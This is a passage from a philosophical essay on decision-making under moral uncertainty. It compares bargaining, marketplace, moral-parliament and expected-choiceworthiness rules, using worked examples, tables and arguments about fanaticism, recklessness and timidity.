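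Another donor has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility initiative, and in anti-natalism, the view that creating people harms them, which favours a contraception initiative. If each representative spends half the money, the two projects cancel out. Both views also see some value in malaria nets. With f, c and m as the fractions spent on fertility, contraception and malaria, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest these values:

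- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Without an agreement, both totals are 0. The Nash solution is to spend all the money on nets, which raises both totals to 3. Neither representative would switch to nets without an agreement, because a dollar that cancels the other side's dollar is worth 10 and a dollar spent on nets is worth only 3.

There is still a deal when credences are unequal, but the split changes. With 60% credence in total utilitarianism, the same formula gives fertility about 12% of the money and nets 88%. But this result depends on how the donor counts hypotheses. If the donor splits total utilitarianism into two versions with 30% credence each, which agree about all three charities, it gets two representatives and the fertility share rises to about 21%. Using the credences as exponents, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do, gives fertility about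 17% with or without the split, so their version seems better here.

A donor can save a child's life through a malaria charity or give to a religious charity that reliably converts people. According to the religion, conversion saves a soul from eternal damnation, which matters astronomically more than saving a life. Even if the donor has almost no credence in the religion, the expected choiceworthiness rule can still direct the whole donation to the religious charity. Under the marketplace theory, a donor with $5,000 and one-in-a-million credence in the religion gives it half a cent.

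Plant (2022), who later co-wrote the marketplace theory, argues in *Wheeling and dealing* that fanaticism is especially troubling when the uncertainty is moral. He compares two alternatives to saving one life for certain. One is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. The other is a guaranteed religious conversion, which would be worth as much as a billion lives if the religion were right, but the donor has only one-in-a-million credence in that religion. Both have an expected value of 1,000 lives, but Plant thinks that only choosing the conversion seems to be a mistake, because the donor believes it almost certainly achieves nothing of value.

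That contrast is hard to maintain. Whether souls face damnation looks like a question of fact, and representatives handle factual uncertainty by maximising expected value. A representative who wants to save as many people as possible would spend their whole share on conversions, even if they gave the religion's factual claims only a one-in-a-million chance of being true. So the donor's protection depends on classifying the doubt as moral, which can be hard, as it was with Sophie's uncertainty about whether chickens are persons.

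### When one project harms another

Owning a share of resources can give an unlikely hypothesis more influence than its credence suggests. Suppose an agent with 100 units of resources has 99% credence in H and 1% in J. According to H, each unit spent on H's project has a value of 1, while each unit spent on J's favourite project has a value of −1,000. J's representative also likes a harmless substitute, but only half as much as J's favourite project.

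Without a deal, J's representative spends one unit on the favourite project, and the total under H is 99 − 1,000 = −901. H's representative will give up a lot to prevent this. The Nash formula gives J's harmless substitute all 100 units if the exponents are equal, and about 12 units if the exponents are the credences, still twelve times J's share.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found this problem with disagreement points, and using the proportional split as the disagreement point doesn't remove it. A rule could forbid representatives from spending their shares on harmful projects, but hypotheses disagree about which projects are harmful. Anti-natalism, for example, counts every fertility grant as a harm.

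### Freedom to do less

Kaczmarek and colleagues see an advantage in their theory not being too demanding. Suppose a man has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car, and the same money could save a child's life. He is confident in common-sense morality, on which donating is admirable but optional, and has a little credence in Singer's view that he must donate. Donating is better on Singer's view and permissible on both, so the expected choiceworthiness rule seems to require him to donate, however small his credence in Singer's view.

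In the marketplace, Singer's representative has nothing to offer the common-sense representative, who doesn't mind how the money is spent. Kaczmarek and his co-authors therefore allow the man either to give everything or to give only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view. If his credence is 10%, he could give 10% and keep the rest.

The same reasoning is less attractive when Jane chooses between foie gras and risotto. If an indifferent representative may choose either way, Jane may order the foie gras, although only the risotto is safe if animal welfare matters. This conflicts with Nash's condition against passing up an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. A defender might answer that the man wants the car, whereas Jane doesn't prefer the foie gras, but then the theory has to explain how self-interest counts.

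### Choices that resist splitting

Literally dividing resources can be disastrous. In another of the paper's examples, a mine is flooding, with 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. Someone has enough time to block one shaft, which would save the animals inside and drown the others. If they partly block both, debris will wash in and kill all the animals. If they block neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries will survive. The person has equal credence in Singer's view, on which the animals have the same status, and in the philosopher Shelly Kagan's, on which saving a canary is worth a quarter as much as saving a giraffe.

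| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

(The published table gives 16 and 8 for blocking neither, which doesn't match the number of survivors, but the argument works with either pair.)

If the bricks are divided in proportion to credence, both shafts end up partly blocked, which is the worst option on both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding the matter equal to the agent's credence in that representative's view. Without a deal, the result is a coin toss over which shaft to block, worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Both representatives do better if they agree in advance that whoever wins will block neither shaft.

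Sometimes no deal between the theories is available. In a version of the trolley problem, pushing a man with a heavy backpack onto the track would save two strangers. The agent has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in a theory that forbids it. Dangling his legs over the track wouldn't be an acceptable compromise, even if it saved one of the strangers, because it would still violate his rights. Under the lottery, there is a 10% chance that the agent pushes him. One of the paper's authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

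They therefore offer an alternative in which the representatives bargain as if the lottery will take place, but the agent then does whatever has the highest chance of being chosen, so it doesn't push the man. They argue that a theory of this kind should recommend a definite action, which a lottery doesn't do, but they leave the choice between the two versions open.

In the indivisible version of the main example, the lottery gives B the same chance as the Nash rule does. Without the lottery, A always wins, and B gets as little as it does under My Favourite Theory unless its representative has something to trade in another decision.

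### One decision with everything at stake

Giving hypotheses shares or votes in proportion to credence can lead to serious harm when an unlikely hypothesis is right about one enormous decision. For example, an agent might have 49% credence that some animals have moral standing, and be able to harm them massively for a trivial human benefit. If this is the agent's only decision, the lottery gives a 51% chance of harming the animals, and the version without a lottery harms them for certain. The expected choiceworthiness rule spares them as long as the agent can compare the stakes.

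Plant gives a similar example about choosing dinner. Someone prefers meat to salad but has 40% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong and 60% that both are permissible. Serving 40% of a salad and 60% of a steak would be a poor compromise, because it would still be very wrong on one view and barely better than salad on the other. A lottery also ignores the stakes. He proposes a trade over time, in which the person eats salad now and later does something the other view favours, such as more charity work.

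How much an unlikely hypothesis can gain from trade depends on the number of other decisions. Suppose two hypotheses, with 10% and 90% credence, disagree about ten decisions. Under the more likely hypothesis, all ten matter equally. Under the unlikely one, a single decision matters 100 times as much as each of the others.

Lottery tickets give the unlikely hypothesis a 10% chance of winning each decision. Its representative can trade away its chances in all nine small decisions, which add up to 0.9 of a decision. That is just enough to compensate the other representative for giving up a 90% chance in the big one. The Nash formula with equal exponents divides the gains from the trade and leaves the unlikely hypothesis with about a 55% chance of deciding the big one. If the agent then follows the most probable plan, it acts on the unlikely hypothesis in the big decision.

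If it had only one small decision to trade, it could raise its chance in the big one to at most 20%. If all decisions matter equally to the other side, a hypothesis with 1% credence needs about a hundred of them to secure one. When there is only one decision, its representative has nothing to trade.

When resources are divisible, the result need not be all or nothing, but the loss can still be huge. If C is true, the marketplace agent's 0.1 units are worth 1,000, when the agent could have achieved 1,000,000. Any method that keeps C from determining the choice gives up value in this way if C is true.

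### The moral parliament

The idea of bargaining as if a lottery will follow comes from a 2009 blog post in which Bostrom described an imaginary parliament. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the proposal more fully.

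One proposal is *proportional-chance voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Under majority rule, 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other 49. When votes determine chances, even 10 delegates voting together would have a 10% chance of getting something the rest would hate, so everyone has a reason to look for a compromise. To avoid choosing an option that hardly anyone supports, the agent lets the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but then takes the option with the most votes.

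In Bostrom's example, someone has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism, the view that only one's own interests matter. The utilitarian delegates would concede most issues to win the ones they care about most. The person might live selfishly except for giving part of their income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing dinner. The table shows which options each of her four views permits.

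| Option | Only human welfare matters (40%) | Vertebrate welfare matters too (30%) | All animal welfare matters (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes |

My Favourite Theory recommends the pork pie, while the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible recommends the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, since no delegates strongly object to it.

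The delegates probably wouldn't agree on the curry if dinner were the only issue. Kira would enjoy it least, so the 40 human-welfare delegates rank it last and have no reason to give up their 40% chance of pork pie for it. They might accept linguine, which Kira would enjoy more, and the vertebrate-welfare delegates would be happy with that. The human-welfare delegates are more likely to accept the curry if the others can offer them concessions on other issues.

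Misleading the delegates also has a drawback. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model*, an online discussion, describes a dilemma about what to tell them. Delegates who believe that votes determine each option's chance of winning have no reason to unite behind one option, but if they know that the most popular option wins, a majority can ignore everyone else.

Suppose Tracy's 98 versions of prioritarianism, with 1% credence each, favour slightly different policies and all regard the utilitarian policy as terrible. Each delegation votes for its own favourite, because it believes that a policy's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, so uniting wouldn't reduce utilitarianism's 2% chance. But the agent actually adopts the policy with the most votes, so utilitarianism wins with 2% against 1% for each other policy. A commenter on Bostrom's post suggests letting delegates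 vote for a lottery over all the policies they can accept. That would defeat utilitarianism if all 98 delegations did it, but they have no particular reason to, because they would expect the same chances either way.

Voting can also produce cycles. Suppose three hypotheses have equal credence and rank three options P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q. In pairwise votes, two thirds of the delegates prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R, and two thirds prefer R to P. Newberry and Ord regard this as a major theoretical defect. Putting more decisions to the parliament at once reduces the damage but makes the result harder to work out.

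A moral parliament can represent the rival rules. If the largest party has all the power, the result is My Favourite Theory. If delegates honestly score every option and the scores are added up, without any deals, the result is the expected choiceworthiness rule. So proposing a parliament settles little until one specifies its procedures.

### The same credences under different rules

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do good effectively, built the *Moral Parliament Tool*, which applies several rules to the same credences. The tool describes each worldview by how much weight it gives to things like animals, future people and avoiding risk. It then scores 19 imaginary charitable projects under each worldview.

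In one test, the researchers modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In a 2019 survey, about 67% of members identified as utilitarians, 12% as other consequentialists, 8% as virtue ethicists and 3.5% as deontologists. The researchers gave two thirds of the seats to forms of utilitarianism and chose nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

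| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Strongly favours reducing catastrophic risks |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Funds shrimp welfare and an AI project |
| Ranked-choice voting | Favours shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spreads money widely, with little for standard global health projects |
| Nash bargaining and marketplace shares | Spread money most widely |

(The tool's marketplace rule lets each worldview spend its own share but leaves out trades.)

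Another test changed the assumed impact of the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that raises awareness of threats to humanity's survival. When every worldview had equal representation, the fund did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. After the researchers made its potential impact ten times larger, the first two rules favoured it, but approval voting still didn't.

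The Nash bargaining allocation changed because the test raised one project's value relative to others *within* each worldview that assigns it value. Multiplying all of a hypothesis's numbers by the same factor would not have changed the allocation, but a mistaken estimate of one project's impact can still redirect the money.

Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, used the same tool in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025). He found that, under the same moral and factual assumptions, the choice of rule could direct at least 75% of resources, and sometimes nearly 100%, to any one of the three cause areas. He also added a tenth project, on reducing the worst pest management practices. This substantially changed the results under the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each worldview ranks it, and slightly changed the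 results under some other rules.

Davis concludes that the choice of rule may matter more than the choice of moral theory, especially for someone whose credence is spread over many theories. He thinks the arguments for any particular rule are weaker evidence than a single randomised trial, which careful donors already distrust on its own. That seems a good reason not to be confident in one cause. But we can't learn much about real charities from the exact percentages, because the projects are imaginary and Rethink Priorities' researchers found it hard to agree on the inputs.

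In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations using a model with 14 worldviews. A reader asked whether giving any weight to effects more than 500 years away would determine the result. Marcus Davis's team replied that doing so could have a large effect, but that some of the 14 worldviews give the far future no weight. By dividing influence among worldviews, the fund can consider the far future without letting it outweigh everything else.

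### Errors that keep accumulating

Guaranteeing shares to unlikely hypotheses can waste more resources the longer the guarantee lasts. Suppose an agent gives every hypothesis at least 5% of each year's resources, regardless of the evidence. If one hypothesis is false and its project is worthless, the agent will have wasted at least 500 years' worth of resources on it after 10,000 years.

The same thing happens in *bandit problems*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Gamblers who always play an inferior machine 5% of the time keep losing at the same rate, long after they have found the best one. If they instead play it with a chance of 1 in 20 in the first round, 1 in 21 in the second, 1 in 22 in the third and so on, they will play it only about six times in 10,000 rounds.

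The natural reply is that shares should follow credences, which change as evidence arrives. Suppose the agent starts with 60% credence in A and 40% in B, A is true, and each year brings one new piece of evidence that is twice as likely if A is true than if B is. B's share falls from 40% to 25%, then to about 14%, and is below 0.1% after ten years. B gets less than one year's resources in total over all future years, whereas with a permanent 40% share it would get 40 years' worth in a century.

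So the objection applies to permanent minimum shares but not to proportional ones. An agent worried about misleading evidence could still consider hypotheses that have lost credence when judging how bad a mistake would be, without permanently funding projects based on them.

The reply assumes that the agent will look for evidence, and Plant worries that the representatives might prevent this. In his example, a philanthropist has 40% credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours reducing poverty, and suspects that studying moral philosophy would bring both to 50%. The poverty representative would then lose by it and should oppose studying. (Plant's text accidentally reverses who gains and who loses.)

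The example is strange, because someone who can already predict that study will lower a credence should lower it now. Suppose instead that a test points to the true theory 80% of the time, whichever theory that is. On average, the AI safety theory's credence will rise from 40% to about 61% if it is true, and the poverty theory's will rise from 60% to about 74% if it is true. Each representative is certain of their own theory, so both expect to gain from the test. They have reason to oppose only inquiries that they think are biased or unlikely to favour the truth.

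None of this helps an agent that expects no more evidence, such as the paperclip agent. With credences of 60% and 40% and linear value, dividing each year's resources proportionally loses 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 48% of the achievable value in expectation. Giving everything to the likelier hypothesis loses 40%, but there is a 40% chance that this policy achieves nothing in every year. The proportional split never loses more than 60%. By choosing the split, the agent gives up another 8% of the achievable value in expectation to rule out losing everything.

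## Why no rule meets both demands in full

Part of the difficulty is a plain contradiction, which takes a few lines to prove and doesn't depend on any published theorem. Suppose an agent has to choose between two options, and one value hypothesis disagrees with all the others about which is better. Two principles look attractive:

- Whatever positive credence the dissenting hypothesis has, it decides the choice if its stakes are high enough.
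- There is some positive credence below which the dissenting hypothesis never decides the choice, whatever its stakes.

If the second principle's credence threshold is 1%, a dissenting hypothesis with 0.5% credence must decide the choice at some level of stakes under the first principle, but can never decide it under the second. The same conflict arises at any other threshold, so no rule satisfies both.

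The preservation demand is weaker than the first principle because it protects only hypotheses with modest credence. An agent can therefore try to meet both demands by letting high stakes prevail only above a certain credence. The trimmed mean sets this threshold at k. The threshold can also be gradual, as with the curve u/(u + 10), where the stakes a hypothesis needs to prevail rise steeply as its credence falls. Suppose the dissenting hypothesis gives the first option a value of s and the second 0, while every other hypothesis gives the first 0 and the second 1.

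| Credence in dissenting hypothesis | Value of s it needs to prevail |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 45 |
| 9% | more than about 114 |
| 8.5% | more than about 458 |
| 8.4% | more than about 1,145 |
| 8.3% | no value is enough |

The contradiction doesn't arise when resources can be divided, because no hypothesis has to win. If each hypothesis's share equals its credence, B gets 39.9 units and C gets 0.1, whatever C's stakes are. In a single indivisible choice, the agent can only give each hypothesis a chance of determining the choice, and those that lose the draw may get nothing.

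### The devil's tickets

Drawing a line is consistent, but it causes other problems. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate this with a story. God gives someone on their deathbed a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap makes the prize ten times larger and the chance of getting it 0.1% smaller.

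| Swaps accepted | Happy years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas define three properties that a theory of uncertain prospects might have:

- *Recklessness*: for any finite prize and any positive probability, however tiny, there is some larger finite prize such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the first prize for sure.
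- *Timidity*: however strictly we define a slight decrease in probability, there is some prize and some slight decrease in the chance of getting it that no larger finite prize can make up for.
- *Non-transitivity*: the theory ranks some A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

Every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive. If a theory isn't timid, we can start with a guaranteed prize and find a larger prize that makes up for a slight decrease in probability, then a still larger one that makes up for the next decrease, and so on until the probability is as low as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. The decreases can't all stay above some minimum probability, because one slight decrease can reach that minimum and another can go below it.

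Timidity may seem worse when other people's lives are at stake than when only one's own lifespan is, and Beckstead and Thomas give an example of this kind. A raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. Suppose someone alters the mechanism so that it saves 10,000, except that it fails 1% of the time and then saves only 999. A second alteration raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each alteration seems clearly worthwhile, since it saves ten times as many people in 99% of cases and one fewer in the rest. After 1,000 alterations, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and a failure saves nobody. Anyone who holds that no number of lives could justify going from a 10% chance to a 9.9% chance has to reject one of these alterations or give up transitivity.

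### A thousand hypotheses

We can build the same chain from value hypotheses. Suppose an agent has 0.1% credence in each of a thousand hypotheses, which share a common scale. It has a thousand options, numbered 0 to 999. Option 0 is worth 1 on every hypothesis. Option 1 is worth 10 on every hypothesis except the first, on which it is worth nothing. Option 2 is worth 100 on all but the first two, and so on. Option 999 is worth 10⁹⁹⁹ on the last hypothesis and nothing on the other 999.

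| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Chooses option 999 |
| u/(u + 10) | Chooses option 4 |
| Weighted median | Chooses option 500 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | Chooses option 899 |
| Rescaling separately for each pair | Ranks each option up to 998 above the one before, but ranks option 0 above option 998 |
| Nash bargaining, with lowest scores as the disagreement point | Gives each option about a 0.1% chance |

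The expected choiceworthiness rule is reckless because it lets one hypothesis with 0.1% credence overrule all the others. The u/(u + 10) rule, the median and the trimmed mean are timid. Under u/(u + 10), option 4 scores 0.995005. Option 5 is worthless on one more hypothesis, so it cannot score more than 0.995, even if it is a googol times better on the remaining 995. The median and the trimmed mean stop at different points, but each also rejects an option that is worthless on one more hypothesis with 0.1% credence, however much better it is on the rest. Rescaling for each pair gives non-transitive rankings.

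Nash bargaining avoids the chain by using a lottery to choose an option. But the lottery has nearly a 50% chance of choosing an option that is worthless under most of the hypotheses.

### Should the agent just be reckless?

Some philosophers think recklessness is the least bad of the three. Harris, in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, gives the example of a donor choosing between two charities. If the donor gives £1,500 to the first, which distributes mosquito nets, it will very probably save a life. The second wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives can continue far into the future, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. A reckless donor chooses the second charity if its success would be good enough.

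*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends choices of this kind. Wilkinson's "fanaticism" is nearly the same as Beckstead and Thomas's "recklessness", but "recklessness" helps to distinguish it from the fanaticism of a rule for combining hypotheses. He argues that avoiding recklessness has consequences that are harder to accept than recklessness itself. One is refusing attractive trades, as in the devil's story.

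Another problem is that the agent must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. For example, an agent that ranks gambles by the expected value of u/(u + 10) prefers a certain gain of 1 to a 10% chance of 20, but prefers the gamble if both prizes are a hundred times smaller. An agent that ignores the extreme ends of the range of outcomes is too sensitive to probability. Beckstead and Thomas point out that it can't prefer a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives to a chance of creating one if the first probability is a trillionth of a percent below its threshold and the second is just above it.

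Another drawback is that the agent's choices depend on remote events it can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument, which works as follows for an agent that applies u/(u + 10) to the total number of happy lives.

| | 50% chance | 0.1% chance | 49.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a distant galaxy, whatever the agent does | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives added by first option | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
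| Lives added by second option | 10¹⁷ | 0 | 0 |

The second option is 500 times as likely to succeed, and success would create a trillion times as many lives. But the agent scores the first option at about 0.501 and the second at just under 0.5, so it picks the first. If the distant galaxy were certain to be empty, the agent would pick the second.

This looks like a strong argument for recklessness. The principle behind it, *separability*, requires that events elsewhere make no difference to which of two local prospects is better. Russell proves that this principle can't be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters. His proof uses three gambles. W is the St Petersburg game, with a half chance of 2 lives, a quarter chance of 4, and so on. X and Y also depend on a bonus coin:

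| Gamble | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | W's prize | W's prize |
| X | 1 life | Twice W's prize, minus 1 |
| Y | Twice W's prize, minus 1 | 1 life |
| X and Y together | Twice W's prize | Twice W's prize |

X has a half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7, and so on. At each level of probability, its prize is one life smaller than W's, so W is better than X. W is better than Y for the same reason. Separability then implies that playing W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than playing X here and Y there. But both combinations produce the same number of lives however the coins land.

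Separability could still hold for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and that would be enough for Beckstead and Thomas's argument. Russell leaves this open, but he doubts that anything supports this restricted principle without also supporting the general one. He thinks that if the general principle is false, we should be much less confident in our intuitions about distant galaxies.

The remaining problem on Wilkinson's list is that the agent may have a preference it knows it would drop if it learned more. Suppose the agent isn't reckless and doesn't rank a certain risky option above a safe one. Russell explains how uncertainty about something irrelevant, such as how many people flourished in the ancient Indus Valley, can force it to change its ranking. With the right kind of uncertainty, the risky option gives at least as good a chance as the safe one of reaching any given total of value,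 and a better chance for some totals, so the agent should prefer it. Yet the agent knows that if it spent years learning exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, it would stop preferring the risky option, whatever it learned.

Wilkinson finds this more absurd than recklessness. His argument relies on a *reflection principle*, which holds that if one option would be no better than another whatever the answer to a question turned out to be, it is no better now. Russell replies that reckless agents violate the same principle, because they have to accept that some gambles, like St Petersburg, are better than every one of their possible prizes. Suppose a reckless agent can play one of two such games, and the second has slightly larger prizes. The second game is better, but whatever the agent learned it would pay, that finite prize would be no better than playing the first.

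So the full-strength reflection principle counts against recklessness. A weaker version applies to questions with finitely many answers. Combined with several other plausible principles, it again implies recklessness about either gains or losses. One of those principles is that known facts about distant places don't affect how local prospects compare. Russell finds every consistent position strange and doesn't endorse any of them. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) replies that a related argument survives these objections and rests on premises one can justify.

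Recklessness also has an unpleasant consequence when infinite value is possible. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than a given sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can build an extremely good finite utopia or look for ways to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the search and continue it even as they become ever more certain that it will fail.

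The practical difference may be smaller at present, since helping humanity to survive and flourish might be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value. But if infinite value took priority, the main reason to avoid smoking would be that a longer life gives someone more time to discover how to provide infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would hardly count.

### One reckless hypothesis may be enough

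Since neither side has a decisive argument, it seems reasonable to have some credence in reckless theories of value and some in timid ones. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this may be enough to make the agent reckless. They assume the following:

1. Each theory the agent takes seriously ranks prospects by expected utility, using its own utility function.
2. The agent's own preferences also rank prospects by expected utility.
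3. If every theory says that A is at least as good as B, the agent doesn't prefer B. If at least one of them also says that A is better, the agent prefers A. (This is the *Pareto assumption*.)

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where every weight is positive. If one of the theories is reckless, its utility function has no upper limit. Multiplying it by a tiny positive weight doesn't give it one, so the sum has no upper limit either and the agent is reckless. (This assumes that the other theories don't count the same prizes as bad enough to cancel the gain.) Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, use Harsanyi's theorem to reach a related conclusion, that any rational procedure for a single decision amounts to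 maximising a weighted sum of the theories' choiceworthiness.

The proof holds even if the weights differ from the agent's credences, and it assumes no comparison between theories. So it goes further than the familiar complaint that high-stakes theories dominate when all theories are placed on a common scale.

If it is absurd for a theory with almost no credence to make the agent reckless, at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result may be an objection to using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty. Such an objection would undermine the main argument for the expected choiceworthiness rule, that doubts about values should be treated like doubts about facts. The Pareto assumption is also less secure when the two kinds of doubt are connected, because the chances of the outcomes may then depend on which theory is true.

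### Which assumption each rule rejects

Applying a bounded curve to each hypothesis keeps the second assumption but violates Pareto. For example, the agent refuses a coin toss that every hypothesis favours. My Favourite Theory also violates Pareto because it gives every hypothesis but one a weight of zero, so Jane's slight credence in animal welfare can't even break a tie.

Nash bargaining satisfies Pareto within a single decision but violates the second assumption, because it can rank a lottery above every option in it. Proportional shares also violate the second assumption, because they split resources even when value is linear and the projects aren't tied. Without trade, they violate Pareto too, as when the fertility and contraception grants cancel out.

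Rejecting the second assumption avoids the theorem's conclusion only if the agent has something to divide, such as the chances in a lottery. Suppose the agent has 99.9% credence in A and 0.1% in C, and must choose between two options without drawing lots. The first option gives A's representative a gain of 100 and C's a gain of 1. The second gives A's representative a gain of 1. Under the Nash formula, the agent chooses the second option if it gives C's representative a gain of more than about 10¹⁹⁹⁸. If the agent can draw lots, the second option's chance stays close to 0.1% no matter how much C's representative would gain.

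This approach also has drawbacks. The agent may want to draw lots again once it sees who has won, and each representative still maximises expected value according to their own theory. If an agent has 90% credence in a reckless theory and owns 100 galaxies, that theory's representative can stake 90 of them on a one-in-a-googol chance. These rules limit how much a reckless theory's representative controls, but not how recklessly they can use it. They offer almost no protection to an agent that is nearly certain of total utilitarianism.

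### Does avoiding comparisons help?

Unlike the expected choiceworthiness rule with a common scale, My Favourite Theory, variance voting and bargaining don't compare the size of one theory's units with another's, so no theory can gain influence just because its units are said to be enormous. But critics argue that these rules have a problem too, because they avoid fanaticism only by giving up *universal domain*, the requirement that a rule handle every possible set of options and theories.

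Normalisation shows what is right in both positions. After range normalisation, giving all 100 units to A scores 0.6 and giving them all to C scores 0.001, whatever C's original units were. Suppose someone then offers the agent more than 600 times as much of what C values as its 100 units could produce. If the agent keeps its scales fixed, the offer scores more than 0.6 and C determines the choice. Harsanyi's theorem would lead us to expect this, because fixed scales are just another set of positive weights.

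If the agent instead resets the scales to include the offer, C's influence stays small. But the agent's choice between two options can then depend on a third it would never take, as Abdullah's choice depended on the rat research. Range normalisation also needs a highest score, so resetting may not be possible if there is no limit to what the agent could be offered. Avoiding comparisons therefore protects the agent from theories with inflated units, but a rule with fixed scales is still vulnerable to very large offers.

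Bargaining doesn't settle the dispute in favour of either side, because it needs no comparisons but can still be fanatical under some disagreement points.

### When expected choiceworthiness is undefined

Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues from what counts as a moral theory, whereas Beckstead and Thomas argue from conditions on preferences. His impossibility results assume only what he calls "reasonable and extremely minimal" definitions of a moral theory. He concludes from them that expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined and that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results.

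Expected choiceworthiness can still be calculated in some cases. In the 100-unit example, the totals are well defined because the example stipulates three hypotheses and a number for every allocation. The problem behind the first conclusion must therefore come from the wider range of theories that a minimal definition admits.

An agent who responds by considering only a short list of well-behaved theories would need a reason to leave out the others. The second conclusion is broader because it also covers bargaining, voting and proportional shares. If it is correct, the failure of expected choiceworthiness isn't by itself a reason to prefer any of them.

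### Refusing to commit in advance

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, would add a fourth possibility to recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity. We could stop treating any formal decision theory as the test of rationality. He compares such theories to models in physics. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are both extremely well confirmed and seem perfectly general, but physicists haven't reconciled them and needn't apply both to every problem. People also made rational choices long before anyone invented decision theory.

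Schwitzgebel thinks decision theory breaks down somewhere in a vague region of very low probabilities and that people may reasonably ignore it there, but he doesn't propose a precise threshold below which probabilities count as zero. He says the same about infinite values. He thinks standard physics suggests that almost every action probably has infinitely many good and bad consequences, which would leave its expected value undefined.

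Richard Chappell, commenting on the post, objects that formal models aren't the source of the problem. Anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they have a theory. If there is no good answer, then there is nothing one ought to do in these cases, and rejecting formal models doesn't change that.

Schwitzgebel replies that it is reasonable not to decide in advance. If the devil really appeared, one choice might be the most reasonable, but nobody can know now which. A lifespan of 10⁵⁰⁰ years is barely conceivable, and it isn't clear that someone would still be the same person at the end of it, or that years of life simply add up. He grants that this means not applying transitivity in every case, but he doubts that any logical principle deserves to be followed without exception.

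This seems a sensible attitude for a person who will never meet the devil, but it doesn't answer Chappell's point about dispositions. It is also harder for an agent like the one in the paperclip case to adopt. Someone has to design that agent, and any procedure they give it, even an informal one, will produce some pattern of choices when the stakes are enormous, even if nobody has worked out that pattern beforehand.
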